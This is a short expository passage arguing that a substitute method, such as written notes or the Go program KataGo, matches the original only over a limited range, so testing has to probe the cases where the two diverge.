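But a substitute usually matches the original only over a certain range. Notes work as well as memory for facts that somebody wrote down, but they won't include a client's tone of voice if it seemed unimportant at the time. KataGo played Go better than any human, but it lost when an opponent built a ring of stones that a competent amateur would have noticed. To find out whether a substitute is good enough, testers therefore have to look at cases where the two methods are likely to give different results. Tests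 made for people seldom include such cases, because the people who take them all use much the same method.
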